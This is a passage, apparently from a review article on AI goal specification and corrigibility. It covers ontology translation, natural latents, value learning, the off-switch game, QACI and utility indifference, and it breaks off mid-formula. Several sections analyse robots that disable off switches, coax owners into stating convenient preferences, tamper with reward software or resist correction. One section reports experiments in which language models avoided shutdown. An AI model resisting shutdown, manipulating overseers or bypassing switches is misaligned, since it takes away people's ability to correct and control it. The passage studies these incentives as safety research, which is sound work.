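De Blanc concedes that the method is ad hoc. The search found several local optima, and the formula gives equal weight to every state, including those the agent will never visit. Taking an average is also a choice. The damp floor's 0.75 measures how closely a damp floor resembles a clean one in the models. It isn't the probability that the floor is clean, since the robot may be certain that it is damp. But the robot treats it as a gamble, so it is indifferent between a floor that is certainly damp and a 75 per cent chance of a clean one. An owner who has slipped on a damp floor might disagree, and the structure of the two models contains no information about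 the owner's preferences.

The method works only for finite-state models that share the same sensors and actions, and it is too slow for large ones. De Blanc presented it as a starting point, and suggested that an agent might instead start with utilities for some states of a single model and generalise to the rest. Later proposals for "goal-models" also try to let an agent repair its goal.

### The diamond maximiser

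These difficulties also arise when the goal is more precise than "clean". *Diamond maximizer* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2015) proposes a test case with a goal that is as precise as possible. The problem is to specify an agent that would create as much diamond as it could if it ran on a computer too large to physically exist. In a diamond, each carbon atom bonds to four other carbon atoms, so the designer doesn't have to convey any complicated human values, and the huge computer removes practical limits on calculation. The designer still has to connect the word "carbon" to a model that the agent hasn't learned yet.

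If the programmers treat carbon atoms as basic objects, their definition stops working when the agent discovers nuclear physics. Yudkowsky's article on the wiki Arbital therefore tries defining a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons, whatever its number of neutrons, and the utility of a history of the universe as the total time that such atoms spend bound to exactly four others. This settles some questions that the programmers couldn't pose in the cruder model, such as whether carbon-14 counts. The article doesn't define "bound", because any precise definition will do as long as the agent scores highest by making diamond. For example, neopentane, a gas in which one carbon atom in five is bound to four others, earns some credit, but this is harmless because the same carbon would earn far more as diamond.

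But protons belong to today's physics. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* points out that the programmers may not know the true ontology of the universe. The agent might then have to translate a definition in terms of protons again, without the programmers' help.

### The pointers problem

Human values are harder still, because nobody has written down a definition to translate. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, considers an AI that wants to help a person, and assumes for simplicity that the person has a world model and maximises expected utility. The argument has four steps:

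1. The person's utility function takes latent variables as inputs. People care about trees, cars and other people, all of which they infer from light and sound.
2. The person cares about the true values of these variables and not about their own estimates. Someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be happy, and never find out whether this is so.
3. The variables are defined within the person's model.
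4. They may therefore correspond to nothing in the world, or in the AI's model of it.

Wentworth gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Tricking this person into believing that ghosts are happy would not satisfy the desire, but there are no ghosts, so it is unclear what the AI should do. Wentworth calls it "a type error" to talk about values actually being satisfied, because values take their inputs from a model, and the world may not contain anything of the right type.

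If the AI plans with the person's model, it makes the person's mistakes, but if it plans with its own, the person's utility function may have no inputs. De Blanc's method would still return an answer in that second case, because the probabilities in $\phi$ must sum to 1. For example, if every state in the person's model contains a happy or unhappy ghost, every state in the AI's model has to map to some mixture of happy and unhappy ghosts.

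The problem remains if the AI asks the person what they value. The AI could show pictures of possible worlds and ask for a ranking, but pictures leave most things out. In Wentworth's example, the AI concludes that people mind mass killings only when the killings appear in the news. If the AI instead asked the person to rank its possible actions, the person would have to predict the consequences, and a premodern person's model might not include an action like genetic engineering. Watching what the person does reveals even less about some values, because a person's choices can't show how much they value the happiness of people whom those choices never affect.

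Wentworth thinks many latent variables refer to something. Examining one tree gives information about other trees, and an alien with a very different model could discover the same pattern and use it to make predictions. A solution would specify when a variable in one model corresponds to something in another, and what it corresponds to.

### Natural latents

Wentworth later worked on this with David Lorell. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. They may explain them with different latent variables, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. Both explanations must be complete, in the sense that someone who knows the latent variable learns nothing more about $X_2$ from $X_1$. This condition is called *mediation*:

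$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

Alice's variable is a *natural latent* if it also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that either part of the world is enough to determine it:

$$\Lambda^A=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately satisfies both conditions. An observer can estimate it accurately from either of two small regions that are some distance apart. Once the observer knows the temperature, they can learn almost nothing more about one region from the detailed state of the other.

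Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever complete explanation Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. A natural latent is enough because its value can be read from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone, so it is information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must contain this information too. For the converse, Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent variable, since it trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's variable must be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so her variable must be a function of $X_2$ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

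The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose two cameras watch the robot's floor, which is dirty with probability 0.5, and each independently reports its condition correctly 99 per cent of the time. One report reduces the uncertainty about the floor from 1 bit to about 0.08 bits on average. By the theorem, any variable that completely explains why the reports agree must determine the floor's condition to within twice that, about 0.16 bits. In Wentworth and Lorell's own calculation, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. One batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other, so the coin's bias must determine the median to within about 0.12 bits.

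If an owner's utility function $u$ depends only on a natural latent, an AI that meets the theorem's conditions can compute $u(f(\Lambda^B))$ from its own model, where $f$ is the function the theorem guarantees. The AI doesn't need to adopt the owner's model or, like de Blanc's agent, search for the map that fits best.

The conditions are demanding, though. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, but people usually replace a model because a new one predicts better. The theorem covers the move from classical to quantum physics only for things that both theories predict equally well. Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given some quantity that can be computed from either one alone.

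A person may also reject a translation that the theorem guarantees. Suppose someone hears groans from the attic and the cellar and explains them by a ghost's mood. Each room's noise reveals the mood, and the noises are independent given the mood, so the mood is a natural latent. In the AI's model, the wind explains both noises. By the theorem, the ghost's mood is then a function of the wind. An AI using this translation would try to keep the ghost happy by sheltering the house, which the person might not agree was what they wanted.

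### Condensation

A person's model contains many latent variables at different levels of detail, and a natural latent is only one of them. Condensation, a theory that Sam Eisenstat published in 2025, concerns how to divide a whole body of information into such variables. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* with the example of an information desk. Each notebook at the desk is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible.

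Suppose the two questions are "What is the robot's first camera transmitting?" and "What is its second camera transmitting?" Each camera transmits one bit about the floor, which is the same for both, and one bit about its own battery. The three bits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This table gives the number of bits the clerk must fetch.

| Notebooks | Question about camera 1 | Question about camera 2 | Both questions |
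|---|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One for each camera | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| One for the floor and one for each battery | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The last arrangement is a *perfect condensation*, because the clerk never fetches more information than the answers contain. The notebook about the floor, which has both tags, is also a natural latent between the two transmissions. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, prove that any natural latent yields a condensation in this way, with at most double the error. The agreement between two natural latents is then a special case of a theorem by Eisenstat. If two agents have perfect condensations of the same data, each latent variable in one is a function of the corresponding variable in the other, together with any variables in the other that help to answer all the same questions and some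 additional ones. This is enough for specifying a goal, since the AI only has to compute the owner's variables from its own.

Perfect condensation isn't always possible. For example, visitors might ask three questions about two fair coins: how the first landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Each answer alone reveals nothing about either of the others, so sharing a notebook between two questions saves nothing, and the clerk needs three one-bit notebooks. But any two answers determine the third, so a visitor who asks all three questions fetches 3 bits to learn 2. Demski also objects that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and that the rule for fetching notebooks seems artificial.

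Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, proposes a looser condition, "almost perfect condensation", under which two agents' variables should still correspond. In the main example, the latent variables are the biases of a set of dice, and each observation might be the sum of two rolls. Eisenstat wants less artificial examples, but acknowledges that the condition is too strict for many natural ones. In a picture of a tree, for instance, one variable might describe the tree's overall shape and others its branches. The theory can separate them cleanly only if the tree is much larger than the branches. In a random walk, two good models may divide the path at different points, so each variable in one depends on a few variables in the other, with no one-to-one match. Eisenstat is still looking for the right theorem for such cases. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates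 that between one and ten full-time researchers work on the whole effort, including natural latents.

### Goals about computations

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel try to make translation unnecessary by giving the goal a domain that is the same in every ontology. In their theory, each hypothesis about the universe may have its own set of physical states, so the goal can't be a function of those states. They argue that if a designer instead gave each hypothesis a map from its states to the terms of the goal, much as de Blanc does, absurd laws would become easy to state, such as a law that a constant of nature doubles if all the paperclips are red. This law is extremely complicated in terms of physics, but an agent that favours simple hypotheses would take it too seriously if its hypotheses already contained a definition of paperclips.

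Their goals are instead about which computations the universe runs. Let $\Gamma$ be a set of *computational universes*, each of which assigns an output to every program under consideration. The physical universe is compatible with some subset $\alpha$ of these. Marcus Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, illustrates this with the sum 7×9. If someone has entered it into a working calculator, then every member of $\alpha$ gives the answer 63, and the universe counts as running the computation. If some members of $\alpha$ give different answers, then nothing in the universe depends on the answer, so nobody has worked it out or laid 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. The agent's goal is a loss function, which it tries to keep low, of type

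$$L:\{(\gamma,\alpha):\gamma\in\alpha\subseteq\Gamma\}\to\mathbb{R}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the computational universe that gives the correct outputs. The *bridge transform* turns the agent's joint beliefs about physics and computations into beliefs about these pairs. A new physical theory can therefore change the agent's beliefs without changing the type of its goal. Ogren adds that this makes it easy to define when two agents have the same goal. All these loss functions have the same domain, whereas the domain of rewards based on an agent's own actions and observations differs from agent to agent.

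Kosoy and Appel say that for a diamond maximiser, the relevant computations are simulations of the physics that defines diamonds. This seems to imply that a computer running the right simulation would count as much as a real diamond. That may be acceptable for a goal about people's experiences, but simulating a clean floor wouldn't satisfy someone who wants their floor mopped.

The original theory also seriously restricted what an agent could value. Its bridge transform could establish that the universe runs a certain computation but never that it doesn't, because a closer look at the physics might always reveal more computations. Infra-Bayesian agents consider a set of probability distributions and prepare for the worst of them. Together these features lead to the *monotonicity principle*, under which running more computations can never make an outcome worse. A selfish agent must then treat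 its own death as the worst possible outcome, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and it can never object to extra copies of itself. An agent also can't prefer a universe without a certain kind of suffering.

People do seem to have preferences of this kind, since we can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel found it most plausible that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but humans are not perfect physicalists. They also considered that the formalism might be wrong, or that we should accept its consequences.

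Ogren presents a revised bridge transform, also due to Kosoy, which assumes that the universe runs no more computations than the agent's beliefs require. This removes the monotonicity principle, so an agent can want a computation not to happen. But it also means that narrowing down the agent's beliefs can add new possibilities, which one wouldn't expect from any account of learning. Suppose there is one program, which outputs either 1 or 2, and only one possible physical state. An agent that considers every combination of output and state possible concludes that the universe doesn't run the program. If it then becomes certain that the output is 1, it concludes that the universe does run the program, a possibility it had ruled out.

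In Ogren's view, the biggest remaining gap is that the theory is not connected to learning theory. The theory still needs a suitable definition of *regret*, the amount by which a learning agent falls short of the best policy, and a proof that physicalist agents can keep it small. Without these, nobody can guarantee that an agent with such a goal would learn to pursue it well.

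## Goals the agent must find out, since 2011

Hibbard's and de Blanc's agents both start with a goal that a designer has written down. A designer who can't write down what people want could instead give the agent a way to find out. In some proposals the goal is an unknown quantity that the agent learns about from evidence. In others it is the output of a computation that the designer has defined but nobody has run.

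### Value learners

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, proposed an agent that is uncertain about its utility function. According to *Value learning*, Dewey rejected plain reinforcement learning because maximising a particular reward can come apart from doing what the designers value. A *value learner* has a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule $P(U\mid h)$, which gives each candidate a probability in light of the history. As *Value learners and wireheading* explains, the agent considers every possible future history $h$, and picks the action $a$ that maximises

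$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid h_t,a)\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h).$$

The agent judges each future by the utility functions it would consider probable if that future came about. For example, a drone delivering a sandwich might not know whether its owner is at home or at work. It has a reason to find out, because the answer determines which delivery counts as a success.

The agent may also have a reason to influence the answer. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner is equally likely to want the floor mopped or polished. Each candidate utility function is 1 if the robot succeeds at that job and 0 otherwise. Mopping succeeds with probability 0.9 and polishing with probability 0.5. If the robot asks and then obeys, its expected utility is $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.5=0.7$. But if it treats every statement by the owner as proof of what the owner wants, it does better to talk the owner into saying "mop", which gives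 0.9. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, analyses when agents that learn values have this incentive. In this example, the incentive disappears if the robot counts a coaxed answer as no evidence, because coaxing and then mopping gives only $0.5\times0.9=0.45$.

The inner sum in Dewey's formula is itself a function from histories to numbers, so a value learner has the same type of goal as Hibbard's agent, though most of that goal's content is in the rule $P(U\mid h)$. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, asks how any system could learn its final values, since judging one against another seems to require a further standard. For a value learner, that standard is the rule, which the designer still has to write. Dewey's later version, in *Value loading*, uses the probability that a utility function is "correct" in a given world. An AI that completely trusts its programmers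 would take "cake is better than death" to be correct in worlds where they have said so.

The designer also has to put the candidate utility functions on a common scale, since the unit of each is arbitrary. If the designer multiplies the function for polishing by 20, a robot that can't ask will polish instead of mopping.

### A reward that only the human knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned the problem into a game between a human and a robot. The game begins with a starting state and a parameter $\theta$ drawn from a prior that both players know, but only the human sees $\theta$. At each step both players act and receive the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$. The robot's fixed objective is to maximise the human's reward, which depends on the $\theta$ it can't see. The robot doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own.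 If it learns that its owner wants coffee, it should make coffee for the owner, not want coffee itself.

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers rewards from the behaviour of a person who acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that acting this way is generally not best for the person. In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers all values of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

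Suppose $\theta=0.51$. If the person acts as they would alone, they make two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot infers that $\theta$ is between 0.5 and 1 and makes 90 paperclips, for a total of 46.92. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The person's own output is worth 0.02 less in the second case, but it teaches the robot enough to raise the total by about 4.

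Neither the human nor the robot can change $\theta$, so the robot has nothing to gain by trying to manipulate it. The robot's knowledge of $\theta$ still depends on its model of how people's actions reflect their values, and many combinations of values and decision rules fit the same behaviour. People's actions also reveal only part of what they value. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem and argues that an AI could solve it by inferring some values from others. For example, if an owner wants clean floors to stay healthy, a robot could predict that they also want clean water without having seen them choose it.

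### The off-switch game

A robot that is uncertain about its goal can have a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and defer to the human, who then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the cleaning robot could polish the floor, and the owner knows what this would be worth to them but the robot does not. The robot assigns probability 0.6 to a value of +1, because the owner would enjoy the shine, and probability 0.4 to a value of −2, because the owner would slip.

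| Move | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Polish at once | $0.6\times1+0.4\times(-2)=-0.2$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to the owner | $0.6\times1+0.4\times0=0.6$ |

Deferring is best because the owner stops the robot exactly when polishing would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. The proof works like that of the classical result that free information never hurts a decision-maker.

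The benefit depends on the robot expecting to learn something. A robot that can learn nothing more about its goal can replace the uncertain utility with its average and behave the same way. If the owner pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth $0.5\times(-0.2)=-0.1$, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, deferring is worth $0.6(1-e)-0.8e=0.6-1.4e$, which is still positive if $e$ is below about 0.43. The robot tolerates less error as it becomes more confident, and a robot that is certain of its goal defers only to an owner who never errs. If the robot thinks polishing has a 0.9 probability of being worth +1 and a 0.1 probability of being worth −2, polishing at once is worth 0.7 and deferring is worth $0.9-1.1e$. With an owner who errs one time in five, deferring is worth only 0.68, so the robot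 bypasses the switch.

Sometimes bypassing the human is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about the action's utility $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they show that the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

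$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead, $\pi'$ is how steeply this probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is the better choice when the robot is very unsure and the human's decisions reliably reflect what is good. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption of a normal distribution and shows that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

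The more serious weakness is that the robot uses its own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose polishing has a 0.6 chance of being good, but the robot puts it at 0.99, and the owner errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that polishing at once is worth 0.97 and deferring about 0.94, so it polishes. With the true probability, polishing is worth −0.2 and deferring 0.53. The off switch was meant for cases where the designers have given the robot a bad prior, and here it fails because of that prior. The designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is of little use to them. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots produced the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced that value more when they had more actions to choose from.

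The game also assumes that the robot can learn about its goal only from the human's decision. If it could discover the owner's taste in some other way, it could disable the switch, find out, and polish only if the owner would like it. This too is worth 0.6, so a robot with an informed owner has no reason to keep the switch, and one with a fallible owner has a reason to disable it. (Some researchers instead build agents to accept correction whatever they believe about their goals.)

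More recent work makes the interaction more realistic, but these limits remain. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference, from which the robot estimates utilities. If the human is boundedly rational, the robot leaves its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about those utilities. The analysis assumes that both sides know the prior, which the paper acknowledges is unlikely in practice.

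### Indirect normativity

A designer can also define a goal exactly without knowing what it is. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the comparison of the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to define and very hard to compute. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, defined a goal in this way. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a way to arrive at values instead of the values themselves. The definition has three steps:

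1. Collect detailed data about one person's brain, and define $H$ as a mathematical model that reproduces its behaviour.
2. Define a hypothetical environment $T$ in which $H$ can use a computer with unlimited power. The simulated person can create pleasant surroundings and a community of colleagues, and spend as long as they like working out what is good.
3. Let $U$ be the number that this process eventually outputs. The AI tries to make $U$ as high as possible.

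In the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, his summary of the idea, Christiano explained that the output is a single number, though people often describe it as a utility function. The goal therefore has no domain. The AI can still affect the number, because the simulated people can simulate the AI and its world, watch what it does, and output a high number if they approve. The AI has to work out what the computation would return if its own program acted in different ways.

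Christiano claimed that this was the first precisely specified goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

### QACI

QACI, or "question-answer counterfactual interval", replaces the model of a brain with a piece of data. Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson developed it at Orthogonal, a research organisation that Leake and others announced in 2023. A person at a computer receives a long string of bits, the question, and later stores an answer on a computer. The goal depends on what the answer would have been if the question had been different. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, define this roughly as follows:

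1. Consider every universe that a program could generate from some starting state, with more weight on simpler ones.
2. Within each universe, look for two large files of identifying data. Somebody made one before the question and the other afterwards, before launching the AI.
3. Look for the actual question $q$ between them, using pairs of programs $(f,g)$. The program $f$ splits the state of the world into the question and everything else, $\tau$, and $g$ puts the two back together. Pairs count for more if they are simple and fast, and if the worlds they produce share most of their past with the original.
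4. Swap in a new question $q'$, such as "return a good scoring of actions". The result, $g(q',\tau)$, is a world that differs in what the person is asked.
5. Follow that world forward and look for an answer that carries the right signature, a long code computed from the answer and $q'$ together.
6. Read the answer as a piece of mathematics. It must evaluate to a function $u:A\to[0,1]$ that scores the AI's possible actions. The mathematics can refer to QACI itself, so the person can pass on further questions and spread the work over many hypothetical intervals.
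7. Combine the scores from all the hypotheses.

With simple averaging, the score of an action $a$ is

$$\text{Score}(a)=\sum_k w_k\sum_u P_k(u)\,u(a),$$

where $k$ ranges over hypotheses about the universe and where the data is in it, $w_k$ is the weight of each hypothesis, and $P_k(u)$ is the probability of $u$ under it.

This goal scores actions, whereas an earlier version scored worlds. In the discussion of *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change*, a team member said the change should let weaker systems give modest outputs, such as readable advice. Maximising expected utility over worlds may be a useful principle for organising a whole system, and Christiano, in *Indirect decision theory*, had been unsure whether maximising expected scores for actions could adequately replace it.

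### Can the definition find the right person?

Orthogonal's researchers argue that a unique file is easier to identify than a diamond or a human being, because the file's content stays the same when physics changes. This avoids some of the problems of translating goals between ontologies, but $f$ still has to find the file in whatever the universe is made of. Checking that $f$ can recover what $g$ inserted doesn't guarantee that anyone in the altered world reads the question. The weight on shared pasts is meant to favour worlds where someone does.

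The person at the computer then controls the AI's goal. If that person wanted to maximise diamonds, so would the AI. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the result of Christiano's version may depend on whose brain the designers choose, at what age, in which environment and for how long. Other critics worried that the simulated people might go mad, drift from their original values, or selfishly tell the AI to serve them instead of us. Christiano replied that the simulated people could make themselves comfortable and bring in colleagues, but granted that their values might change. For example, people who realised they were hypothetical might start to care more about hypothetical people.

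A similar argument took place in the comments on *The formal goal is a pointer*, an April 2024 defence of QACI. A critic asked what would happen if the person resembled Mao Zedong or the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. The post's author was 60 per cent confident that nearly everyone would converge on the same values if they were rational enough. The critic preferred to point the AI at a social process that most people could trust. That seems wiser than relying on a 60 per cent chance, though somebody would still have to define the process.

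### Hostile hypotheses

A definition that searches all possible universes may find planted copies of the data. If a distant civilisation simulated the question and supplied its own answer, it would gain influence over the AI. Leake and Persson try to prevent this by favouring the matching world that is closest in time, and by using a hard-to-reproduce signature as the identifying data. The signature is $2^{31}$ bits long and takes a lot of computation to produce, so that the search programs can't easily generate an answer instead of finding one. But Leake and Persson have no formal test for whether a search program has computed a signature itself.

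Bounding the scores limits the damage a hostile hypothesis can do, but one with little weight can still decide a close question. Suppose honest hypotheses have a total weight of 0.9 and score cleaning at 0.80 and waiting at 0.75, while a hostile one with weight 0.1 scores cleaning at 0 and waiting at 1. The weighted average is $0.9\times0.80=0.72$ for cleaning and $0.9\times0.75+0.1=0.775$ for waiting, so the AI waits. Leake and Persson suggest that a bargaining rule might work better than averaging because it could make threats less effective, but they say the choice is unsettled.

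### Computability

No computer could run these definitions. QACI sums over every possible program, and Christiano's simulated person may run computations of any length. The usual reply is that an AI can have well-founded beliefs about a definition's output without running it. People can tell that Christiano's $U$ would probably be low if the AI tortured anyone, so a capable AI should too. *The formal goal is a pointer* defends QACI in the same way, arguing that a very capable AI will understand human values anyway, so its goal only has to point to them.

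A commenter on Christiano's proposal found a gap in this argument. Suppose the designers give the AI only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, and define $H$ by a brute-force search for data that matches it. People who know where the hash came from can still predict that $U$ assigns torture a low value, but an AI can't work this out from the definition alone. Christiano answered that the AI could use people's understanding of each other, or ask them. The commenter doubted that it would know what to ask, since nobody can express "torture" in the formal terms of its goal.

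So the reply shows that the goal doesn't have to be computable, but not that an AI would understand it early enough. Until then, the AI might gather resources at people's expense, because resources are useful for almost any goal. Christiano later favoured definitions based on questions about real people in futures that the AI could bring about, partly because an AI seeking power would need to answer such questions anyway.

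Orthogonal's plan requires a formal goal and an AI that can take such a goal as input and pursue it. By April 2024 Orthogonal had a detailed candidate for the goal, though several components were still provisional, and it had not published a design for the AI. In the 2024 defence, its author acknowledged "lots of problems with QACI" and had no idea how Leake planned to train a system to pursue the goal.

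## Editing a goal the agent already has, since 2015

Designers who have given an agent the wrong goal will want to replace that goal, and the agent may have a reason to stop them. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent considering a change to its goal can only use its current goal to compare the futures with and without the change. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books and could acquire the goal of burning them. It would be content to burn books after the change, but it gives that contentment no weight because it now wants to keep them.

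The talk lists three exceptions, and in each the agent still judges the change by its present goal. An agent might have a goal about its own stored utility function, such as keeping the stored value at zero. It might delete parts of a very large utility function that it never expects to use, to save memory. Or it might add a desire for revenge and show this to its rivals, because a credible threat of retaliation deters attacks.

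The logics of goal adoption described earlier include rules for dropping goals, but the programmers choose those rules and the agent follows them. Omohundro's agent can plan around any attempt to change it.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems. In their model of goal change, the agent chooses two things at each step, an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. The value of a choice $a$ after history $h$ has the form

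$$Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\bigr],$$

where $h'$ is the history one step later, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V^{\pi}(h')$ is the value of continuing with policy $\pi$. If the agent can change its own goal, the designer has to decide which utility function $u$ stands for, the present one or the future one. The same question arises for $\pi$.

Suppose the cleaning robot looks after a floor that gets dirty every day. A clean floor is worth 1 per day, cleaning works with probability 0.8, and $\gamma=0.9$, so cleaning every day is worth $0.8/(1-0.9)=8$. The robot could also clean today and give itself a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. Assume it would then stop cleaning.

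| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to follow | Value of keeping its goal | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the goal it will have then | either policy | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present goal | its present policy | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | its present goal | the policy its new goal would produce | 8 | 0.8 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that it is always optimal for a hedonistic agent to rewrite its goal so that everything earns the maximum. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy this. An ignorant agent is indifferent between all self-modifications because it doesn't realise that they would change its behaviour, so it may damage itself by accident. They also prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations it actually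 reaches. It may still rewrite itself to compute faster. Hibbard had already proved that an agent would not modify its utility function if it changes itself only for a strict gain.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each self-modification would do. It also doesn't cover tampering with inputs. A realistic chess program whose goal is its reward would not rewrite that goal, but it might still alter the software that reports the reward.

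A realistic agent serves its original utility function well even if that function is wrong, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the agent will then resist correction. If its designers meant the function to change as the agent learned about their values, the agent will also want to stop that learning. Dewey's value learner avoids this second problem because its rule for learning is part of a single, unchanging goal, but this gives it a reason to resist any change to the rule.

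Philosophers dispute how common this incentive is. *The Veto Variable* (Clark 2026) reports an analysis by Gallow in which randomly chosen desires bias an agent towards preserving those desires but don't guarantee that it will. Gallow finds no such bias towards survival. Clark answers that if a goal takes time to achieve, an early shutdown hinders it, whatever is true of random desires. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) objects that an agent can have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that this respect may outweigh the gain from staying switched on. That seems right, and it fits Omohundro's argument, because an agent that puts enough weight on people's wishes will accept a correction when its present goal favours accepting it.

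Experiments on language models don't settle the matter. Thorstad describes a test by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut this rate to 2 per cent for o3, 0 for GPT-5 and 72 per cent for Grok 4. A team at DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The resistance looks more like confusion over conflicting instructions than like agents protecting their goals.

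### Utility indifference

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for an agent with no incentive to resist correction in the first place. They studied the simplest kind of correction, a button that shuts the agent down, and wanted a utility function that would

- make the agent shut down when somebody presses the button,
- give it no reason to prevent a press,
- give it no reason to cause one,
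- let it build successors and helpers only if they also obey the button, and
- otherwise leave it pursuing its normal goal.

"Corrigibility" (2015) rejects adding penalties for deception and for blocking the shutdown button. An agent that still wants to avoid shutdown would look for ways to influence people that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. The paper compares adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Omohundro similarly points out that an agent averse to changing its own code could build a proxy to run the changed code instead.

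"Corrigibility" (2015) questions whether making an agent uncertain about its goal, the idea behind the later off-switch game, is enough to make it accept correction. The designers may have made a mistake in specifying how the agent resolves its uncertainty. An agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction might try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

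Their main candidate adapts a method from *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). Suppose a robot gets a utility of 10 for completing a task and 0 for being switched off. There is a 0.5 probability that somebody will press the switch before it finishes. Disabling the switch lowers the robot's utility by 1.

| Robot | Leave the switch alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $0.5\times10+0.5\times0=5$ | $10-1=9$ |
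| With the switched-off branch topped up to 10 | $0.5\times10+0.5\times10=10$ | $10-1=9$ |

The plain robot disables the switch and the compensated robot doesn't.

The size of the payment matters. If being switched off were worth 20, leaving the switch alone would be worth 15, and the robot could get 20 by pressing the switch itself. Soares and colleagues prove that too low a payment gives an agent a reason to prevent a press and too high a payment gives it a reason to cause one. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might even do harm on purpose so that people would press it. (*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) nevertheless proposes agents whose goal is to be shut down, since one that learned to escape human control would use this ability to switch itself off. It argues that the danger of manipulation is not so serious.)

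A fixed payment also stops being right as soon as the agent's prospects change, so the designer has to make it depend on what the agent does. In the formal model, the agent takes an action $a_1$, makes an observation $o$ that shows whether anyone has pressed the button, and takes a final action $a_2$. Let $U_N$ be its normal utility function and $U_S$ one that rewards shutting down properly. The combined function is

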